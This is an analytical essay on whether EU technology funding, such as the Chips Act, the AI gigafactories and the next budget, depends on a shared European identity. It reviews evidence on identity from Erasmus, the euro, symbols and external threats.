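The European Chips Act aimed to give Europe 20% of the world semiconductor market by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the likely share was 11.7%. Germany had offered Intel about €9.9 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel abandoned the project that year because it was in financial trouble, so a stronger European identity among German voters would not have helped.

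Identity may still partly explain the reliance on national money. Governments probably expected voters to accept a subsidy at home more readily than one abroad, and Kuhn and Kamm's experiments suggest they were right. But the EU's 2021–2027 budget was already fixed when the Chips Act was proposed, so the Commission could find little new money without a new agreement among all the governments. Both explanations predict reliance on national money, so this case cannot show how much each mattered.

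Gaia-X is a clearer case. Germany and France launched it as a European answer to the American cloud companies, and large majorities say they want one. It became an association that writes standards for describing and connecting cloud services. Microsoft, Amazon and Google joined, and the French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021, partly in protest at their influence. No government put up the billions that a rival cloud would need, and few customers promised to use one. The project failed despite public approval, as the rival explanations predict. Most organisations choose a cloud provider for its price and features, so a stronger European identity would probably not have made them switch.

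### The borrowing of 2020

The Covid recovery fund is the strongest evidence that Europeans will share large sums before they share an identity. In July 2020, after four days of talks, EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion in 2018 prices and to give away €390 billion of it as grants. Italy was the largest recipient. Everyone could see who would pay and who would gain, and the decision needed unanimity in the Council and approval in all 27 countries. Finland's parliament, where it needed two thirds of the votes cast, approved it by 134 to 57 in May 2021. National plans had to spend at least a fifth of the money on digital projects, so the fund was also one of Europe's largest technology funds.

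People who emphasise identity can point to how bargaining changed the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The Commission had wanted €500 billion in grants. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden resisted, and the other governments won their consent with smaller grants and larger rebates. The governments also presented the fund as a one-off response to an emergency that was nobody's fault, a justification that would not apply to a chip fund. The EU has since borrowed for defence, but mainly to make loans that the recipient countries must repay.

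Still, a veto and a weak common identity did not stop the largest transfer in the EU's history. The pandemic made agreement urgent and spread the benefits, since German exporters also needed Italian customers. The final payments are due by the end of 2026, and repayment starts in 2028 and can run until 2058. The governments now negotiating about technology have to cover those repayments from the same budget.

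### A "CERN for AI" and seven gigafactories

European AI researchers have asked for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years, according to Hoos and Irgens. They want a public research centre, set up by treaty, where scientists from many countries would work together and then take what they learned home. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris that she had launched the idea. The Commission has since described the AI gigafactories and a bundle of research grants as similar to a CERN for AI, and Hoos and Irgens accuse it of playing with words.

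Unlike CERN, the EU's planned AI gigafactories will be built and run by private consortia, at a cost of at least €4–5 billion each. The EU and the participating states will not pay for construction. Instead, they promise in advance to buy computing time, which gives the builders a guaranteed customer, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them.

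The EU money planned for AI investment has shrunk since it was announced in Paris. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) traces the figures from a €50 billion Commission contribution to €20 billion for gigafactories, and then to a legal ceiling of €4.12 billion from existing programmes. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 commits only €1 billion from the current budget, and a further €4 billion has to come from the next one.

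The European Commission's tender for AI Gigafactories has two parts, one for sites with at least 75,000 advanced processors and one for sites with at least 100,000. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the 18 countries that have signed up to buy computing time together. Ten are "participating" states, which appear to be the candidates to host a site, and eight are only "contributing".

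| | Smaller sites | Larger sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, at most | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Participating states | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Contributing states | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| EU money in the first phase | €0.4 billion | €0.6 billion | €1 billion |
| EU money in the second phase | €1.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €4 billion |

If each site is in one country, at most seven of the 18 participating countries can host one, leaving at least 11 without. The three or more unsuccessful candidates may not have to pay, because EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body that runs the tender, says each state commits to covering its share of a site on its own territory. The eight contributors are therefore the clearest examples of countries that will pay without hosting. They are Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden. The EU's half comes from the common budget, so all 27 members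 help to fund it. At least 20 of them would do so without getting a site, including nine, such as Austria and the Netherlands, that have not joined the purchase.

Eight governments have thus volunteered for something close to what identity-first advocates consider hard. They get computing time in return, though, so the deal is more like a purchase than a gift. The sums are also small. The EU's €5 billion is about €11 per resident, spread over several years. France has tied its own money to French soil, offering to order €100 million of computing time from whichever project wins a site there.

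In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects the AI gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, although cross-border sites are possible. Spreading them out has a disadvantage, as Hoos and Irgens count physical concentration among the reasons for CERN's success. Perhaps Europeans do not feel enough like one people to put everything in one place, but politicians in countries with a strong national identity also like to spread contracts across constituencies. CERN's founders agreed to put it in Geneva when Europeans had much less in common politically than they do now.

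### Why the gigafactories are late

In October the Commission moved the tender's deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence, because bidders tend to wait until the last day. The reasons given for the later delays are more useful. On 5 November EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budget procedures and submit their commitments. The deadline for the larger sites then moved to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still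 expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

The trouble is with finance ministries, builders and customers. It doesn't look like popular resistance, since the polls show wide support for European digital services. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita* ("Promises versus reality"), blames bureaucracy for holding up the Czech project. Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for the first phase of a gigafactory but still had no agreement on it in late October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Spain is bidding with a consortium that includes the Catalan government, a bank, a builder and a telephone company.

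It is also unclear who will use the plants. Europe has few AI companies large enough to fill one. Open Future points out that the tender therefore allows big foreign cloud companies to be main customers, and that the services they sell from the sites may escape the sovereignty conditions. Most of the chips will also come from abroad, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) describes a Commission report that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. A government with a strong national identity would face the same difficulties with chips, power and customers.

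### From the June package to Dublin

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in early June 2026 as part of its Technological Sovereignty Package, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Science|Business, it would set four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI services and require public bodies to use a higher level for more sensitive work. American providers could still serve much of the market. The proposal can pass by majority vote, but deciding which providers qualify for each level will probably reopen the dispute over the cloud security label. A country such as Ireland, which hosts many American data centres, has different interests from one that hopes to build its own cloud companies.

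About a week later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. No European government had any say in the US decision, which demonstrated the danger that the package was meant to address. Like the pandemic, it was a shock that could reach every member state at once.

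EU leaders met on 18 and 19 June, six days after the order. *Outcome of the European Council meeting, 18‑19 June 2026* (Drachenberg, Papunen and Zamponi, 2026) lists competitiveness and the next EU budget among the main subjects, alongside Ukraine and the Middle East, but the governments were still deadlocked on the budget in November. This suggests that an outside threat is not enough to make Europeans pool money. However, nineteen days without two AI models is a mild emergency compared with a pandemic, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a long cut-off would do.

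In September, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* proposed getting around the deadlock through an alliance of willing member states, which would use the parts of the supply chain that Europe already controls, above all ASML's machines. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the strategy aims for 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Even if world capacity only doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has now. Margrethe Vestager, the former competition commissioner and a member of the group that produced the strategy, said that governments were not taking AI seriously. The strategy evidently treats vetoes and a lack of urgency as the obstacles, since it would start with the countries that want to go ahead, as CERN and Airbus did.

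The 27 EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI's dangers, briefed them. It also reports that the gigafactories had stalled because governments were fighting over competitiveness spending in the next budget. The meeting was informal, meant for what the Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* calls "open political discussion", so nobody expected binding decisions.

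Von der Leyen told the leaders that technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion of investment and promised a financing proposal for their next meeting (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). That is 100 times the EU money planned for the gigafactories, though her figure covers both public and private investment. According to a note for the meeting, European investors had yet to match some of the large, risky investments that foreign investors make (EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026)). The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that they would hold their own meeting of technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

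### The budget that has to pay

Two weeks after Dublin, the talks on the 2028–2034 budget broke off without agreement. The €4 billion for the second phase of the gigafactories is only about 0.2% of the €1.78 trillion that Costa had proposed. It is delayed because it is part of a package that also contains farm payments, regional aid, defence and the pandemic debt, and any government can hold up the whole package over any one of these. The unanimity rule is therefore the most direct explanation for this delay.

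The veto is not a complete explanation, because a government has to want to use it. Germany and Sweden want a smaller total budget, perhaps partly because their voters dislike paying for other countries. If those voters saw Spaniards as their own people, their governments might give way sooner. But Germany is also a candidate for one of the larger gigafactories, so it could gain from a bigger budget for them, and Sweden has agreed to contribute to the smaller ones without hosting any. Both governments seem quite willing to pay for common computing but much less willing to pay for the rest of the package.

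Spain and Italy are also candidates for the larger sites, and they want more money for farming and poorer regions. A separate fund for computing might therefore pass more easily than the budget as a whole, with the countries that wanted it paying in proportion to their use. But the poorest countries, which would most need others to pay for them, would get the least computing time. A fund that helped them generously would again raise the question of what countries owe each other.

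Bids for the larger gigafactories are due on 30 December, less than two weeks after the leaders next try to agree on a budget. By then the companies will want to know whether the second phase, which has four fifths of the EU's money, will go ahead.

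## Whether policy can create a European identity

The leaders cannot strengthen European identity before they meet again on 17 and 18 December. People who think common spending needs a shared identity have to plan in decades, and the EU has been trying to foster such an identity for about 50 years.

In December 1973 the nine governments of the European Communities, the EU's forerunner, issued a Declaration on European Identity. It listed democracy, the rule of law and human rights among their shared values, but it mainly concerned relations with the rest of the world, and probably few citizens read it. In 1984 national leaders set up a committee to bring the Communities closer to ordinary people. The committee, chaired by the Italian politician Pietro Adonnino, delivered two reports in 1985 that called for a flag, an anthem and student exchanges, among other things. The leaders adopted the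 flag of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body, and took Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" as the anthem. The student exchange programme, Erasmus, followed in 1987. The euro notes introduced in 2002 showed invented bridges and windows, so that no country could claim them.

Governments have resisted some EU efforts to build a shared identity. The constitution that French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005 would have written the flag and anthem into the treaties, and the Lisbon Treaty that replaced it left them out. In 1997 the Commission produced a comic strip for schoolchildren called *The Raspberry Ice Cream War*, and the EU's own office in London declined to distribute it. The EU is most restricted in schools, because Article 165 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it support education but not harmonise national education laws. *Does ERASMUS Student Mobility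 Promote a European Identity?* (Sigalas 2009) argues that standardised Europe-wide schooling would meet fierce opposition and weaken the EU.

### Students abroad

Researchers have studied Erasmus more closely than the other efforts. One of the aims the 1987 law gave it was to strengthen contact between citizens "with a view to consolidating the concept of a People's Europe". Thirty years earlier the political scientist Karl Deutsch had argued that people who trade, travel and write to one another across borders can develop a "we-feeling".

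Former Erasmus students tend to feel more European than other graduates, but some may have gone abroad because they already felt European. Mitchell (2012) describes a debate over whether the exchange or the European identity comes first. To find out, researchers have to survey both exchange students and students who stay at home, before and after the exchange.

In the academic year 2003–04, Sigalas followed 161 students, mostly British, who left English universities for the continent, 241 continental students who came to England, and 60 students who stayed at Reading. Before anyone travelled, 39% of the British students who were staying saw themselves only in terms of their nationality, compared with 19% of the British students about to leave. By the end of the year these shares had barely changed, so the exchange explained little of the difference between the groups. In a 2010 journal article,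 he concluded that Erasmus does not strengthen European identity and can even weaken it.

In *Why Educational Exchange Programmes Miss Their Mark* (2012), Theresa Kuhn argued that university students are already very likely to feel European, so a term abroad can hardly increase the share who do. People with less education might respond strongly, but they leave school before these programmes begin. Kuhn based this on Eurobarometer surveys of the general population and did not follow students through an exchange.

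Mitchell (2015), in *Rethinking the 'Erasmus Effect' on European Identity*, used a larger panel and reached the opposite conclusion. She surveyed students at 28 universities in six countries in autumn 2012 and again in April 2013. Of the 1,729 in her sample, 1,435 went abroad. The share of Erasmus students who ever thought of themselves as European rose from 90% to 95%, while the share among those who stayed at home fell from 89% to 86%, a drop that could be due to chance. She also combined three questions about attachment to Europe, closeness to other Europeans and pride in being European into one score. The table compares her scores with Sigalas's, all on a scale from 0 to 6.

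| Students | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell: went abroad | Combined score | 3.79 | 3.91 | +0.12 |
| Mitchell: stayed at home | Combined score | 3.78 | 3.21 | −0.57 |
| Sigalas: left England | Attachment | 3.51 | 3.72 | +0.21 |
| Sigalas: came to England | Attachment | 3.90 | 3.82 | −0.08 |
| Sigalas: stayed at home | Attachment | 2.57 | 2.60 | +0.03 |
| Sigalas: left England | Pride | 4.04 | 4.14 | +0.10 |
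| Sigalas: came to England | Pride | 4.31 | 4.00 | −0.31 |
| Sigalas: stayed at home | Pride | 2.73 | 3.08 | +0.35 |

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. Pride rose by 0.10 among Sigalas's students who left England and by 0.12 among Mitchell's Erasmus students. Sigalas counted his result as no change because, among 156 students, a rise that small could easily be chance. Mitchell had 1,332 students, so she could be confident of the rise she found. Several panels smaller than Mitchell's, including one of 400 students from thirteen countries, also found no effect, but they too may have been too small to detect one of this size.

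Most of the gap that Mitchell found comes from the students who stayed at home, whose score fell by 0.57. If the news that winter, during the euro crisis, was turning students in general against Europe, then going abroad protected people from a large fall, and the effect of Erasmus is the whole difference of 0.69. The stay-at-home group may instead have been unusual, because universities recruited it by different methods and only 261 of its members gave usable answers both times. In that case, the effect could be as small as 0.12, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

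A subtler selection problem also remains. Mitchell's two groups, unlike Sigalas's, started with nearly identical scores, so the students who went abroad were not already more European. But they may have been the sort of people whose attachment to Europe would have lasted through a bad winter even if they had stayed home.

Mitchell's best evidence against Kuhn is that, of the 149 Erasmus students who at first never thought of themselves as European, 100 had begun to by April. Part of that change may be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Sigalas found that among students with low attachment to Europe, attachment rose from 1.93 to 2.35 even when they stayed in Reading.

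Britain explains some of the disagreement. Of the five nationalities best represented in Mitchell's sample, only the British felt less attached to Europe after their time abroad, and students who went to Britain also became slightly less attached. Everyone in Sigalas's study either came from an English university or went to one. Now that Britain has left the EU, his results are probably a poor guide to an exchange between Portugal and Finland.

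A third panel study, Stoeckel's *Contact and Community* (2016), followed 1,206 German students who went abroad and 291 who did not, and questioned them before departure, after the first term and about six months later. Contact with other foreign students strengthened European identity more than contact with people from the host country. The effect was larger for those who had felt less European at the start, which supports Mitchell's findings, and it lasted after they came home. Mitchell also found that students who socialised a lot with Europeans from third countries gained about 0.8 points more than those who hardly did, while spending time with compatriots was associated with a smaller gain.

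Friendship seems to matter too. UACES's *‘Nobody falls in love with a Common Market’*, which presents Kuhn's research, reports that purely practical contact increases support for the EU less than sociable contact does. A joint AI laboratory where researchers from twenty countries shared offices and a canteen would come fairly close to these conditions, whereas a chip plant would not bring together taxpayers from the countries that paid for it.

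Even if the larger estimate is right, Erasmus reaches too few people to raise the EU average much. About 300,000 students took part each year by the mid-2010s, according to LSE (2016). At that rate, 9 million people, or 2% of the population, would take part over thirty years. If each of them permanently gained 0.69 points, the average European's score would rise by 0.014. The programme might still matter more if former participants go on to run ministries, which was part of the original reasoning, but the panels did not follow anyone for that long.

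### The euro, symbols and news

The euro reached nearly everyone in the countries that adopted it, so it should have been better than Erasmus at creating a European identity. But measuring its effect involves the same selection problem. Danish and Swedish voters rejected the currency in referendums, and a country that votes against the euro may already be moving away from Europe for other reasons. A difference in European identity between the euro countries and the rest would therefore not prove that the currency had caused it.

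*What a feeling?!* (Ciaglia, Fuest and Heinemann, 2018) reports that the overall level of European identity in Eurobarometer surveys appears fairly stable over three decades, a period that included the arrival of the euro and most of the growth of Erasmus. This stability makes it unlikely that they had a large effect on identity. It does not prove that they had none, because identity might have fallen without them, particularly during the debt crisis.

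In an experiment published in 2003, the political scientist Michael Bruter found that good and bad news about Europe changed people's civic identity, while symbols such as the flag did more for their cultural identity. He then ran a much longer experiment in six countries, described in *Time Bomb?* (2009). For two years, participants received a regular newsletter whose news about Europe was mostly good or mostly bad, with or without pictures of European symbols. The slanted news seemed to have little effect while people were receiving it, perhaps because they distrusted it, but the effect appeared some months after the newsletters stopped.

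Bruter's experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the Erasmus panels because he randomly assigned what participants received. It is of limited help to the EU, though. The EU can put its flag on a bridge, but it does not write the news, and bad news had as strong an effect as good news. Voters in a real campaign would also receive newsletters from the other side, which the participants did not.

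If symbols mostly strengthen cultural identity, a campaign built on them could also have unwanted effects. *European identities and immigration attitudes* (Woeffray and Wasserfallen, 2025) uses Eurobarometer data to compare people very attached to Europe but not to the EU with people very attached to the EU but not to Europe. The first group was more hostile to immigration from outside the Union, which fits Hans Kundnani's worry about cultural identity. But in the paper's experiments in seven countries, people with a civic identity were also less willing to admit immigrants they saw as distant, such as Afghans and Muslims, so a civic identity would only partly address his worry.

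People could decline almost everything the EU has tried, so the evidence concerns whether an identity takes hold when officials offer it. The measured effects are small. None of the evidence covers coercion, almost none covers teaching, and it cannot settle whether officials have any right to try. Ciaglia and colleagues would like the EU to do more, including an Erasmus for pensioners and an EU public broadcaster, but they think politicians should not "nudge" citizens into becoming better Europeans, because identity is a private matter. They defend exchanges and information as ways of helping people to judge for themselves. That defence works well for the pensioners, who would meet other Europeans and draw their own conclusions. It is harder to apply to a broadcaster funded by the EU, which has a stake in the argument.

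### Threats from outside

Some advocates of a European identity expect external threats to create one where programmes have not. Kai Gehring tested this idea in *Can External Threats Foster a European Union Identity?* (2022), using Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2014. He compared how identity changed in member states close to Russia and in those further away. Within Estonia and Latvia, he also compared the majority with the Russian-speaking minority, who had less reason to feel threatened. European identity, trust in EU institutions and support for common policies all rose more among people who faced the greater threat. Because he compared changes, long-standing differences between the groups cannot explain the result. Something else that changed in 2014 still could, such as the content of Russian-language television.

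Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began while a special Eurobarometer survey was under way across the EU. The timing of an interview had nothing to do with the respondent's politics, so it is reasonable to compare people interviewed before and after the invasion. Among the 26,502 respondents, support for the EU was about 4 percentage points higher afterwards, or 11% of a standard deviation. That difference is about the same size as the smaller estimate for Erasmus, but the change reached the whole population within weeks.

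Support is different from identity, but the two seem to have moved together. Woeffray and Wasserfallen cite two studies that found a stronger attachment to the common European cause after the invasion. One of them, *Rallying around the EU flag*, compares attitudes to European integration before and after it. A threat may also make an existing identity more prominent without creating a new one. People hold several identities at once, and an event can bring one of them to mind for a while. In that case, the feeling should fade as the event leaves the news.

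This evidence is weakest on whether the effect fades. The 2022 effect was somewhat larger among people interviewed later, but the survey ended in April. The 2020–2025 panel surveys showed that support for EU powers in social policy rose after crises and then fell back. Feelings of EU citizenship have been steadier, and pressure from Washington has so far moved them by no more than a couple of points. Bien and Heermann's experiments on American pressure last winter concern support for digital rules, so they would not settle what happens to identity either.

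It is also unclear whether such feeling makes people willing to pay more for European technology. Estonia is one of the countries where Gehring's argument should apply most strongly, yet Estonians are among the Europeans least willing to pay more for an EU-based digital provider. A threat can draw people towards Europe and the United States at once, and perhaps, as in Poland, people who fear Russia value the American alliance and see little to gain from giving up American software.

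### AI policy as a statement of who Europeans are

The EU has also used technology policy to describe what Europe is. Ulnicane, who has written on the EU's AI policy, notes that the debates in Brussels have involved soul-searching about what Europe stands for, as well as discussion of indicators and legal instruments. Two studies examine this language in detail.

Von Essen and Ossewaarde (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and European identity*, read nine Commission policy papers, 71 speeches and 67 press releases from April 2018 to May 2021. They looked for references to European history, values and purposes, then for arguments that combined them. The Commission presented AI both as a danger to European values such as privacy and non-discrimination and as something Europe needs to remain prosperous and true to itself. It dealt with this tension mostly by promising that European AI would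 be "trustworthy" and "human-centric".

The two researchers think these words add little. The Commission repeated them constantly but seldom connected them to any particular European value, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Japan, uses them too. The Commission relied more on benefits, such as better cancer diagnosis, and on a flattering history in which industrial revolutions spread from Europe to the rest of the world, with little mention of the suffering that came with them. It also argued that AI required unity because separate national rules would break up the single market, which is partly an argument for the Commission's own role.

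Von Essen and Ossewaarde expected to find a lot of "othering", or defining a group by contrast with outsiders, but did not. Although the Commission criticised American companies and kept its distance from China, it invited anyone who shared its values to cooperate and said that technological sovereignty was "not defined against anyone else". Coletti, Ducci and Moro (2025) examined 20 official documents published since 2018 and reached a different conclusion in *Digital Sovereignty and the EU’s Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*. In their reading, the EU builds its identity mainly in opposition to the United States, which lets AI develop without restriction, and to China, which uses it to control people.

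Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of documents. Coletti and her colleagues take some of their sharpest contrasts from a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, whose work von Essen and Ossewaarde deliberately excluded. Coletti and her colleagues also searched for labels such as "China as a competitor", so they were more likely to notice rivalry. A contrast need not imply hostility, however. The same documents call for cooperation with the United States as a like-minded partner. A writer who wanted to unite Europeans against an enemy would probably have avoided this.

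The two studies help explain what officials want Europe to mean, but neither asked any citizens. Coletti and colleagues write that the EU "actively constructs its identity" through its approach to AI, by which they mean its standing among other powers. A government can have a clear image abroad that its own people hardly notice. The surveys suggest this is roughly true of the EU. Most Spaniards, for example, had not heard of digital sovereignty, and a message is unlikely to make people feel European if it has not reached them.

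Von Essen and Ossewaarde suggest that showing people direct benefits might do more to create a European identity than committing to values on paper. If AI policy does affect how strongly people identify as European, it will probably be because they used a right the law gave them, for example to get a biased hiring program corrected, and knew that the right came from Europe. It is too early to look for this effect, since the AI Act's duties for hiring software may still be a year away.
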